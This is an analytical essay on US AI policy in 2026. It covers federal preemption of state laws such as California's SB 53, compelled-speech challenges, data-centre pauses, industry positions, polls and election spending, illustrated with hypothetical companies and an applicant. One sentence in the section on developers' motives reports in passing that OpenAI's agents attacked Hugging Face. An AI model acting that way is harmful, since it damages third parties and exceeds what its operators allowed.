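Congress first tried to preempt state AI laws by statute. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year freeze on these laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove its own version. The freeze would have overridden state laws without replacing them with federal duties.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The funding threat may be the order's strongest pressure on states, because a state could lose money without a court ruling on its AI law. The state could sue, arguing that Congress never attached such a condition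 to the money.

On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that asked it to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and their rules on government use of AI. They would also keep their zoning powers, including those over the location of AI infrastructure, so the plan left room for local limits on data centres.

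Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but not general laws, common-law remedies or rules on how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that Trahan had already faced considerable opposition over the freeze.

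Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found no existing preemption statute that used the draft bill's phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could say with confidence which state laws the freeze would block. The draft defined development as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing its training objectives and deciding whether it is safe to release. A state law against training models on stolen medical records might therefore have been preempted, even though the draft's frontier rules dealt with catastrophic risk, not stolen data. Bullock thought the federal duties were the best yet proposed, but that such broad preemption would make the bill do more harm than good. He wanted each federal duty to preempt only the equivalent state duty.

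The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the statement treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The executive order had suggested the underlying argument, which is that if a state makes a developer alter a model's truthful outputs to avoid unequal results, the developer may have to deceive its users, which the FTC Act forbids.

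EPIC, the privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law. EPIC's position is stronger, since a policy statement only announces how an agency reads a statute, and judges would decide for themselves whether the statute conflicts with Colorado's law. The case for preemption also assumes that a model's prediction about a job applicant is a "truth" that correction would falsify. Elena's score of 58 rested on a misread career break, so correcting it would have made the output more accurate.

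The FRONTIER bill followed on 23 July, with no expiry date for its preemption but a much narrower scope.

### What section 9(b) would override

The U.S. House text would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: what they disclose about catastrophic risk, how outsiders audit their handling of it, and which safety incidents they report to governments.

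The word "new" could refer to obligations that states create after the federal act, in which case SB 53 would survive, or to obligations that go beyond the federal ones, in which case California could keep any duty that federal law also imposes. The ban on enforcing state laws, and not only on adopting them, suggests that Congress means to override existing laws too. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets, but it isn't part of the bill, as California's lawyers would certainly point out. Deleting "new" would remove the ambiguity.

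Another problem is that the preemption covers more companies than the federal duties do. It applies to AI developers, defined as almost anyone who builds, trains or owns a model of any size, while the federal duties start at 10^26 operations. On disclosure and audits, a state could argue that it may still regulate smaller models because the bill defines catastrophic risk only in terms of frontier models. That argument would be weaker for incidents, because the incident clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". Read literally, this could include the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. A court would probably avoid that result by relying on the clause's heading, which mentions frontier AI, but the clause itself should say "frontier".

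The bill would also block state duties before their federal replacements begin. If it became law on 1 March 2027, section 9(b) would apply at once because it sets no later date. Large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a federal framework, and the Commerce Department would have until 28 August 2027 to open its channel for incident reports. California couldn't enforce its own framework and reporting requirements in the meantime. A transition clause could keep each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

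Savings clauses list what a preemption statute does not override. Under this bill, states keep generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and control over their own purchase and use of AI.

| State rule | Section 9(b), as introduced | With the November floor |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: framework and transparency reports | Fall | Survive if more protective |
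| SB 53: incident reports | Fall | Probably fall, because the July bill's rule is stricter |
| SB 53: whistleblower protections | Survive | Survive |
| SB 315: annual audit | Falls | Unclear, because the federal audit is almost identical |
| Colorado-type notice, correction and review | Survive | Survive |
| Colorado-type documents from developers | Probably survive | Probably survive |
| Data-centre pause | Survives | Survives |

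SB 53 would lose its main duties, except possibly the requirement that Larkfield follow the framework it publishes. Following a framework is not disclosure, an audit or an incident report, so California could argue that it may still sue Larkfield for breaking a framework published under federal law. A court might well treat the duty to publish and the duty to follow as inseparable, though.

The whistleblower protections would survive because none of the three areas covers how a company treats its employees. They would also become more important because, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out, the federal bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

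Illinois would lose nearly all of SB 315, including the audit, though victims could still sue for negligence under general law.

In return, a state attorney general who opted in would receive the federal incident reports and could sue under the federal act. But if the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait, so a lenient federal settlement could end it.

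Section 9(b) would barely affect a Colorado-type law, because Dunmore's notices don't concern catastrophic risk. The part most vulnerable to preemption is the requirement that Pellworth, the hiring-software vendor, document its product. The savings clause for deployers applies only if the state imposes no substantive obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". Pellworth could argue that Congress must therefore have meant to override such obligations. The better answer is that Colorado doesn't need the savings clause, because documents about a hiring tool fall outside all three areas.

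New York's pause regulates buildings and power supply, so section 9(b) wouldn't affect it either.

### Deciding which law is more protective

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published an outline that would turn this ceiling into a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she hadn't released the full text.

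If a federal statute sets a floor for state laws, someone has to compare each state law with it. Unless the statute gives that job to an agency, a judge will do it after a developer or a state sues, and judges in different states may disagree.

Suppose a company with revenue of $600 million a year has trained a frontier model and spent $700 million on AI over three years. California requires it to have a safety framework because its revenue exceeds $500 million, but the FRONTIER bill doesn't, because its AI spending is below $1 billion. Tarn, the start-up with heavy spending and little revenue, would need a framework under the bill but not in California. California's rule is therefore more protective for the first company and less protective for Tarn. If a judge compared the laws as a whole and found California's weaker, the first company would have no framework duty under either law. If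 the judge compared them company by company, both companies would need a framework.

Federal health-privacy rules also set a floor. They require a provision-by-provision comparison of state and federal law and define what makes a state rule "more stringent". The FRONTIER bill could use a simpler test, under which a state duty survives unless obeying it would force a developer to break the federal act. That would protect stronger state laws without the need to rank them, but a developer might have to file several versions of the same report.

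### When a state can make a company speak

Even if Congress does not preempt SB 53, a developer could argue that forcing it to publish a safety report violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to compelled speech. Few laws pass this test, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

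Laws that require factual disclosures in commerce face an easier test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose the possible costs. A state may compel a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and isn't unduly burdensome.

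The Supreme Court declined to apply the *Zauderer* test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which involved a California law requiring licensed pregnancy centres to tell clients about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court reasoned that the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and that abortion was a controversial subject.

Two 2024 decisions of the federal appeals court that covers California involved laws that more closely resemble AI disclosure requirements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that the state probably couldn't make social-media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, because this forced them to state opinions on contested subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it held that the state probably also couldn't make online businesses assess, in reports for the state, whether their services might expose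 children to harmful material.

A developer could cite both cases in a challenge to SB 53. A model's release date and test scores are facts, but a developer's conclusion about whether the model might help to kill more than 50 people is a prediction on which experts disagree. California could reply that the law lets developers choose their own thresholds and describe their own practices, and that the danger comes from weapons and cyberattacks rather than from ideas the state dislikes. California's position looks reasonably strong where the law requires developers to disclose facts, and weaker where it requires forecasts. Drafters can reduce the legal risk by requiring developers to publish which tests they ran, the results and what they did next, instead of asking whether they consider the model dangerous.

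The main test so far concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a general summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. It argued that the summary was compelled speech, that the law was too vague to follow, and that publishing details of its datasets would destroy their value as trade secrets. The last claim relies on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property that the government must pay for if it takes them.

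In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 during the case, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. xAI had described its trade secrets in fairly general terms, which made it hard to show that a summary would reveal them. The decision was preliminary and doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. A law with a clear trade-secret exception, such as SB 53, is less open to the property claim.

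### The suits against Colorado's 2024 law

xAI also sued Colorado in April 2026, before the state's original AI act was due to take effect. It claimed that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force it to change what its Grok model said to suit the state's views. It also argued that the act was vague and regulated business outside Colorado. The argument about out-of-state business has been difficult to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the farms were in other states.

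The Justice Department joined the dispute with a different claim, based on equal protection. It repeated the administration's argument that a duty to avoid disparate impact pushes companies to treat people differently by race or sex. It also challenged an exception in the act that did not count a tool as discriminatory if a company used it to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

Both claims had weaknesses. A hiring tool's score for Elena is hard to describe as xAI's speech, though a general chatbot's answer is easier to describe that way. Companies can often narrow a gap without considering anyone's race or sex, as Dunmore could. The diversity exception was more vulnerable because it allowed conduct for one purpose that the act otherwise prohibited.

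No court decided these claims, because Colorado replaced the act in May and federal courts rule only on live disputes. The repeal therefore does not settle whether the old act was constitutional, and a state that revives its duty of care could face the same claims. They would be weaker against Colorado's new act, whose notices mostly state facts about what a company's software did.

### Pauses, property rights and zoning

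The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and a rule that goes too far in restricting an owner's use of land can count as a taking. The leading case on moratoria is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the water. Landowners argued that the pause had deprived them of all use of their land for that time, so the agency automatically owed them compensation.

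The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that a temporary moratorium isn't automatically a taking. Courts should instead weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action. The Court added that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve special scepticism, but it did not consider the 32 months at Tahoe too long in themselves.

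Suppose Larkfield paid $40 million for its site in upstate New York and could earn 8% a year on that money elsewhere. A one-year pause costs it $3.2 million, and it can still sell the land or build a warehouse there, so a court would be very unlikely to find a taking. A company that has spent $700 million on a half-finished data centre loses $56 million a year at the same 8%, and has few other uses for the building. Its claim is much stronger if it had every permit when it started work and the pause has no end date, as in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. If it won, taxpayers would normally have to compensate it, but the pause would continue.

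The more likely reason for a local pause to fail is that the council had no power to adopt it. Local governments have only the powers that their state gives them. California lets a city adopt an emergency land-use pause for 45 days by a four-fifths vote, and extend it to two years at most. New Jersey forbids most development moratoria unless there is a clear and imminent danger to health. In *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the state's planning law gave townships no power to suspend development while they revised their rules. A council should therefore check its state's planning statute before it copies another town's moratorium.

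Governors face a similar limit. If a statute requires an agency to decide permit applications by a deadline, a developer can argue that only the legislature may suspend that duty. New York's order mostly covers applications that were incomplete when the governor signed it, which probably makes it easier to defend.

A permanent ban may also be challenged as exclusionary zoning, the use of land-use rules to keep something out of a community altogether. Courts developed the doctrine mainly to stop suburbs from excluding cheap housing, but some states also apply it to businesses. In Pennsylvania, a township that bans a lawful use everywhere has to justify the ban on grounds of public health, safety or welfare. Michigan forbids a total ban where there is a demonstrated need for the use and a suitable place for it. A ban like Monterey Park's would be at risk in either state. A township there would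 be safer if it allowed data centres in one industrial zone, with strict limits on noise, water and distance from homes.

### Congress after the November elections

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If they all voted together, they would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

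A bill that overrode stronger state laws would therefore need Democratic support in both chambers, while a bill that preserved them would need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says preemption by Congress is far less likely than before the election, because Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a floor. It also calls gridlock a real possibility. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes opportunities for bipartisan bills but says their scope and timing are uncertain.

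The FRONTIER bill was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If both chambers don't pass it before January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, with or without the floor. The Justice Department can keep challenging state laws in court without a new statute, and Trump will control the department until January 2029.

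## Who supports each instrument and why

Support for one of the three instruments does not reliably predict support for the others. OpenAI has asked for a stronger disclosure law while continuing to build data centres, and a town that votes to keep out a data centre may have no view on frontier frameworks.

The table gives a dated statement or action for each position. A dash means only that the table cites none.

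| Group | Disclosure by frontier developers | Civil-rights and consumer duties | Pauses on data centres or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For: asked California to strengthen SB 53 (August 2026) | – | Pledged to pay for its data centres' power (March 2026) |
| Anthropic | For: endorsed SB 53 (2025) | – | Against: its chief executive called pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" (November 2026) |
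| Google | Signed a voluntary accord that includes outside audits (September 2026) | – | Same power pledge as OpenAI (March 2026) |
| Meta | For: called SB 53 a "positive step" (2025) | – | Same power pledge (March 2026) |
| xAI | Mixed: sued over California's training-data law (December 2025), signed the accord (September 2026) | Against: sued over Colorado's first AI act (April 2026) | Same power pledge (March 2026) |
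| Investors behind Leading the Future | Want one national framework (February 2026) | – | – |
| Industry groups | CCIA wants one national standard (December 2026) | Against: CCIA asked for a veto of Connecticut's SB 5 (May 2026) | Against: American Edge Project opposes blanket bans (October 2026) |
| AI safety groups | For: Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants a stronger FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | ARI defended Utah's child-safety bill (February 2026) | Machine Intelligence Research Institute staff want a global cap on training (November 2025) |
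| EPIC | For: wants Congress to match the strongest state laws (December 2026) | For: objected to Colorado's narrower act (May 2026) | – |
| Unions | AFL-CIO opposed a freeze on state laws (June 2026) | – | – |
| Food & Water Watch | – | – | For (October 2026) |
| Local residents | – | – | For: approved 40 of 41 local measures (November 2026) |
| Conservative populists | Institute for Family Studies defended Utah's bill (February 2026) | Same bill, for its child-safety duties | Humans First toured the country against data centres (October 2026) |
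| State lawmakers | 203 opposed a federal freeze on their laws (June 2026) | Colorado's narrowed their duties (May 2026) | Those in 16 states considered bans (September 2026) |
| White House | Against Utah's bill (February 2026) | Against disparate impact rules (April 2025) | Against: the interior secretary called a pause a "surrender flag" (March 2026) |
| Republicans in Congress | Jay Obernolte co-wrote the FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | – | Most reject a national pause (March 2026) |
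| Democrats in Congress | Lori Trahan wants to keep stronger state laws (November 2026) | Senator Ed Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act (September 2024) | Split: Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for, John Fetterman against (March 2026) |

### Why large developers back disclosure

Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, said in September that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The developers might believe the risks are real, find disclosure cheap, or want a uniform rule instead of stricter ones.

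Low cost could explain much of AI companies' support for disclosure laws. Larkfield would probably write a framework and a system card for its customers anyway, and California's maximum fine is tiny compared with its revenue. If so, companies should oppose duties that cost more, as OpenAI, Google and Meta did in 2024 when they opposed SB 1047 and its duty of care. A year later Meta called SB 53 a "positive step", according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, an article critical of the White House's AI policy. Low cost explains Anthropic's position less well, because in 2024, after legislators had made some of the changes it wanted, the company wrote that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

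A company that wants uniformity will care most about how state and federal laws fit together. OpenAI said it was "really pleased" with a clause in SB 53 that lets California accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. Its president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour a single national approach. The fund's affiliated nonprofit has urged Congress to adopt the White House's plan to override state laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's*. Brockman's donations are his own, though, and don't establish what OpenAI wants.

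Belief in the risk is the hardest motive to establish, because a company can gain from appearing to believe in it. The best evidence is a company giving up time or money when no law requires it to. Anthropic delayed training its next model, and it has given about $40 million to a fund that supports candidates who want stricter rules. But it may also expect strict rules to burden its rivals more than itself, since it already has a large safety staff. OpenAI's motive for requesting a stronger SB 53 is also unclear, because the company made the request a month after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when it had a reputation to repair.

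Trahan's plan to let stronger state laws survive the FRONTIER Act is a better test of why companies support federal rules, because developers would take on the federal duties without getting a uniform rule. A company that mainly wanted uniformity would have little reason to support the new version, while one worried about catastrophe would have as much reason as before.

### Present harms and catastrophic risks

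EPIC says it wants privacy and other civil rights at the centre of AI policy. The case for putting present harms first is that the victims already exist and researchers can measure what happened to them. Dunmore has rejected Elena, and Larkfield's plan for preventing a pandemic won't help her. Rules to prevent a disaster that has never happened are also much harder to evaluate.

People who put catastrophic risk first can reply that a court can compensate Elena later but can't undo a pandemic, and that a disclosure law covers only a handful of companies, so it burdens far fewer employers than a law on hiring software. Both arguments are sound, but neither shows that a legislature has to choose between the two kinds of law. They cover different companies and need different officials, so they compete mainly for legislators' time.

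The two camps have often both worked against federal preemption. In February, ARI accused the White House of being willing to "steamroll" any state law that got in the technology industry's way, including laws to protect children.

Narrower preemption of state laws can divide consumer groups from safety groups. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the broad freeze on state laws in the June discussion draft. It endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors limited preemption to catastrophic risk, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. A consumer group would lose little under this version, but a safety group would lose the main duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the FRONTIER Act an improvement that still needed "critical changes".

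### Why data-centre pauses unite left and right

Nicole Ghio of Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, calls opposition to data centres "very much a unifying issue". Her group counted at least 26 resolutions, pauses or bans that California officials passed or proposed between June and October, according to La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*. Humans First, a conservative group, finished a national "Data Center Revolt" tour in the state in October.

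Opponents of data centres give varied reasons. In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed a data centre in their community, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. The researchers also asked for reasons in people's own words. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, their article in Talking Points Memo, reports that 28% of answers mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or its industry, and 10% utility costs.

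A pause suits all these people because it stops the project without requiring them to agree on what happens next. If Larkfield offered to pay for its own power plant, the coalition would probably split, because people who distrust AI would still object.

People who want local control also disagree with Senator Sanders because his bill would stop a town from having a data centre even if it wanted one. He wants a national pause so that "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" can't make decisions about AI alone, according to *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026).

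Unions have interests on both sides, because building data centres employs electricians while the software they run might replace office workers. Both the Sanders bill and the conditional pause that Ohio's governor-elect supports call for union jobs. These terms may be partly meant to keep construction unions in the coalition, though that is an inference.

Most members of Congress from both parties reject a national pause. Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, argues that it would hand the lead in AI to China. The American Edge Project, an industry coalition, argues that a town loses its bargaining power if it bans data centres outright. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among the companies that promised President Trump in March to pay for new power generation and grid upgrades. The promise addresses complaints about electricity bills but not concerns about AI itself.

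Local anger has changed some Republicans' positions. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas announced a halt to new permits after saying his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In Utah, the president of the state Senate, who had championed a proposed AI campus of up to 9 gigawatts, lost his primary in June.

### Utah's HB 286

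A Utah bill shows how far Republicans disagree about disclosure. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. Its compute and revenue thresholds, published safety plans and 15-day deadline for incident reports closely followed California's SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill also required a child-protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach.

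A Utah House committee voted 8–0 to approve HB 286 on 27 January (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On 12 February the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. It gave no reasons. The bill never received a final House vote and died in March.

The timeline in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House "circled" the bill, or put it on hold, on 5 February, before the memo was issued. The memo therefore can't have caused the first delay, though it may have ended any chance of revival. Melissa McKay, who worked for a Utah child-safety group, said in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the confusion the memo created doomed the bill.

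The bill's Senate sponsor said the White House had raised national-security concerns but didn't explain them, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concern about state law affecting national security (Cabrera, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, 2026). Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted that national security was the real reason, pointing out that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had also pushed to loosen controls on chip exports to China.

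Sacks usually objects to state AI laws on the grounds that companies can't cope with 50 different sets of rules. That argument applies poorly to HB 286, since most of its duties matched ones the same companies already had in California.

An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking its promise to leave child-safety laws alone. In the administration's defence, only part of HB 286 concerned children, and Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots, which had more specific protections for minors, continued to advance after the memo. The most plausible reading is that the White House objected to any state duty on frontier developers, even a light one proposed by its own party, though a one-sentence memo can't prove this.

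After his dispute with the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a June Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in 2027 and that Utah legislators are considering mandatory audits. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

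### Audits in exchange for preemption

The main bargain in Congress is between people who want outside audits and people who want to override state laws. The June draft combined audits of large developers every six months with a three-year freeze on state laws.

Trahan told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard." She wanted preemption to expire so that Congress would have to review whether the law was working. Two technology trade groups supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected to the preemption, as did the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft couldn't serve as a basis for productive talks.

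What developers will accept in exchange for preemption depends on how much state laws cost them. Suppose each different state law costs Larkfield $2 million a year, and federal audits would cost $10 million.

- With three state laws, Larkfield pays $6 million and would reject the trade.
- With ten, it pays $20 million, and the trade would save it $10 million a year.

State laws can therefore help win federal duties even if those duties later replace them. But a state that copies California adds little to Larkfield's costs, so it puts little extra pressure on the company to accept a federal deal. The calculation also leaves out the risk that Congress will repeal or weaken the federal duties once the state laws are gone. In June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the draft's preemption clause to attack state protections in court.

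The FRONTIER Act narrowed what the states would lose, and Trahan's November outline changed the deal again. If stronger state laws survive, Larkfield pays for the federal audit and may still have to pay to comply with state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats can demand more after the election, but they still need some Republican votes, so they may have to offer developers something else.

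At a Washington panel on 1 December, the head of CCIA, the technology trade group, said he wanted a consistent national standard and didn't see preemption as an end in itself. He wanted legislators to define what an AI audit would measure before requiring one. EPIC's executive director replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts settle any direct conflicts. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast points out that $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue based on CCIA's own assumptions about AI adoption.

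Other bargains involve data centres. December's permitting law, for example, gave data centres new duties to pay for power and limited lawsuits against energy projects. A disclosure law would not be enough to end the pause proposed in Sanders's bill, so safety groups that want a disclosure law soon have a reason to keep that campaign separate from the one for a pause.

### What the polls asked

Surveys show broad support for regulating AI, but few questions describe a complete legal duty, so respondents can favor regulation without knowing what a frontier framework is. An Annenberg survey cited by Hendrix found that 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little.

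On disclosure by developers, Rep. Doug Fiefia's office claimed in a release that 90% of Utah voters supported his bill, HB 286 (Utah Policy, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*). This is weak evidence, because the claim came from the bill's sponsor and a question that mentions protecting children will attract support. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that 74% of registered voters wanted large data centres to disclose their electricity use, but it didn't cover the risks of AI models.

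The evidence on consumer duties is also mostly about children. Model Republic cites an Institute for Family Studies poll in which 90% of respondents wanted Congress to address chatbots' harms to minors before overriding state laws. A similar share wanted families to be able to sue AI companies for severe harm to children. Neither question measures whether voters want Dunmore to audit its hiring tool.

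Pauses have had much more polling, and some sponsors have a stake in the results. ARI campaigns for AI safety rules, and its president co-founded the political fund Public First. Milltown Partners, whose poll KFGO reported, advises AI companies. *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?* (Becker and Sagatelova, 2026) reports a survey for Third Way, a centrist group that prefers making companies pay for power. In Oregon, VanderHart (2026) reported a poll by DHM Research, a Portland firm.

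| Poll | Sample | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI, July 2026 | 2,202 registered voters | Clear rules that allow "responsible" data centres, or a halt to all new ones | 57% rules, 23% halt |
| Milltown Partners, 2026 | National poll | Support, oppose or neither, for a moratorium on construction | 49% support, 16% oppose |
| DHM Research, August 2026 | Oregon voters | Support or oppose temporarily blocking new AI data centres | Two-thirds support |
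| Third Way, March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Build if communities are reimbursed for water and power, or oppose because of pollution and other harms | 43% build, 41% oppose |

The halt gets the least support in ARI's poll, where the alternative offers public input, community funding and protection from higher bills. The halt also sounds total, because it covers "all new data centers" with no time limit. People who would accept either policy have to pick one, so the 23% probably understates how many would tolerate a temporary pause. The other two moratorium questions leave out the alternative, so they probably overstate how many prefer a pause to strict rules. The samples also differ, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

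Support for data centres also falls the closer they are to voters' homes. Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April for *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). About 36% supported building data centres nationally, 25–26% in their local area, and 17–18% near their own home. National support had been 65% in March 2025.

The same poll tested whether mentioning AI changed the answer. National support was 35% when the question mentioned AI and 37% when it didn't. If half the sample saw each version, the two-point gap could easily be due to chance. Mentioning AI may matter less than campaigners on either side assume.

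Offering a neutral option also changes the results. Gallup found in March that 71% opposed an AI data centre in their area and 27% were in favour, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). In a later Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that let people choose neither, 61% were opposed, 14% in favour and 25% neutral. Milltown's poll is an outlier, with 38% supporting a data centre near their home and 34% opposing one. A legislator should check its full questionnaire before relying on it.

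ARI's question about a specific project may be the most useful for drafting. If a data centre disclosed its electricity use, paid for its grid connection and went through public review, 58% of respondents would let it proceed and 24% would still stop it. This suggests that many opponents would accept strict conditions, although ARI didn't specify how close the project would be to respondents' homes.

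### What the election money bought

Two networks with money from the AI industry spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future gets most of its money from Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and wants light national regulation. Public First wants stricter oversight. One of its funds raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

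| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 (85%), with two races not yet called | 10 (59%) |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published soon after the election. The win rates are a poor measure of either network's influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. It lost several of the riskier races it entered, including a Senate race in South Carolina.

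Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost his congressional primary in June even though Public First spent nearly twice as much on his race as its rival, Leading the Future. The spending may have contributed to his defeat, but we can't tell from one race how he would have done without it. Leading the Future's attack on Bores also led OpenAI employees to protest and Brockman to withdraw a planned second donation of $25 million to the group.

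People who vote for one of these candidates don't necessarily support the donors' AI policy. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Leading the Future planned advertisements on subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, often without mentioning AI. The candidates it backs don't always agree with its donors either. The network spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

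Its spending could still help block a law, since 41 senators can stop most bills. Meta planned to spend a separate $65 million on state elections. In state legislatures, a few friendly members can also keep a bill from leaving committee.

### What the November vote can prove

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres either crucial to their vote for Congress (23%) or a major factor in it (33%). The subject ranked last of the five issues tested, below government corruption (90%) and the cost of living (89%), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026).

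NBC asked voters how much AI and data centres, combined as one subject, mattered to them, but not which policies they wanted. A voter angry about a local power line and one who wanted faster construction could both have called the subject crucial. The result shows that many voters cared about the subject, but not that they supported SB 53 or bias audits.

Opposition to local construction is much clearer. It reached 76% in the NBC poll, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans shared it, though most still voted Republican. In the August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after the researchers accounted for party and ideology. The issue may have won votes for Democrats, or people who already disliked Trump's government may have come to dislike the data centres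 he promotes.

The local ballots are the best evidence that people will vote for restrictions, not just tell pollsters they want them. Residents approved 40 of 41 measures in one count, though Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* notes that trackers differ. These places aren't representative of the country, because measures are more likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. The measures ranged from outright bans to advisory votes, so residents who voted yes may have wanted anything from no data centres at all to a say over the next one.
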